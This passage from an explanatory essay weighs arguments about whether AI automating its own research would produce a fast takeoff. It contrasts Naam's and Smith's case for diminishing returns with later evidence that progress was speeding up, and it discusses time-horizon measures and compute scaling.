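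As Smith summarises his reasons, AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and each increase in its ability speeds up research by less than the one before. Faster progress would also take exponentially more compute and money, and there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating. Lambert (2026) similarly concludes in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

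Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's and Google's own figures for time horizons, which fall far short of benchmark-based estimates. He also compares them with AI 2027, an influential scenario in which AI research is soon automated. AI 2027 forecast time horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because the tasks OpenAI's systems could complete in real work lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

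The size of the gap is only weak evidence of diminishing returns. A much shorter time horizon could still be growing at the same percentage rate, and it would then reach any given length, only later. His argument depends on the slower growth, which covers only four months.

Whether returns look diminishing also depends on what is plotted. Suppose that developers use four times as much compute each year, and that their models gain 0.55 units a year on the Rosetta Stone scale. Each further gain of 0.55 units then needs four times as much compute as the last, which looks like severely diminishing returns. But Ho and colleagues' conversion makes 0.55 units equivalent to a time horizon 7.6 times as long, so if the same models are measured by time horizon, quadrupling the compute more than quadruples the result.

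Ord points out that one natural scale can show increasing returns while another shows diminishing ones. Naam can reply that the conversion to time horizons fails for real work, and his company data support this. That is a good reason not to trust the more optimistic graph, but it doesn't make the other one correct. Neither graph measures how much faster research goes when AI improves, which we need to know to estimate the strength of the loop.

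Later evidence counts against Naam's September 2026 claim that progress wasn't accelerating. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI has released losses that had suddenly begun to fall faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. These findings don't refute the rest of Naam's argument, because progress can accelerate even as discoveries get harder if effort grows quickly enough.

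Naam's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's, because a loop with a fifth or a tenth of the necessary strength isn't close to the threshold. They may disagree partly because they are measuring different loops. While people still do much of the work, better AI speeds up only the rest, so the feedback could be weak now and become much stronger as AI takes over the remaining tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway improvement. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.
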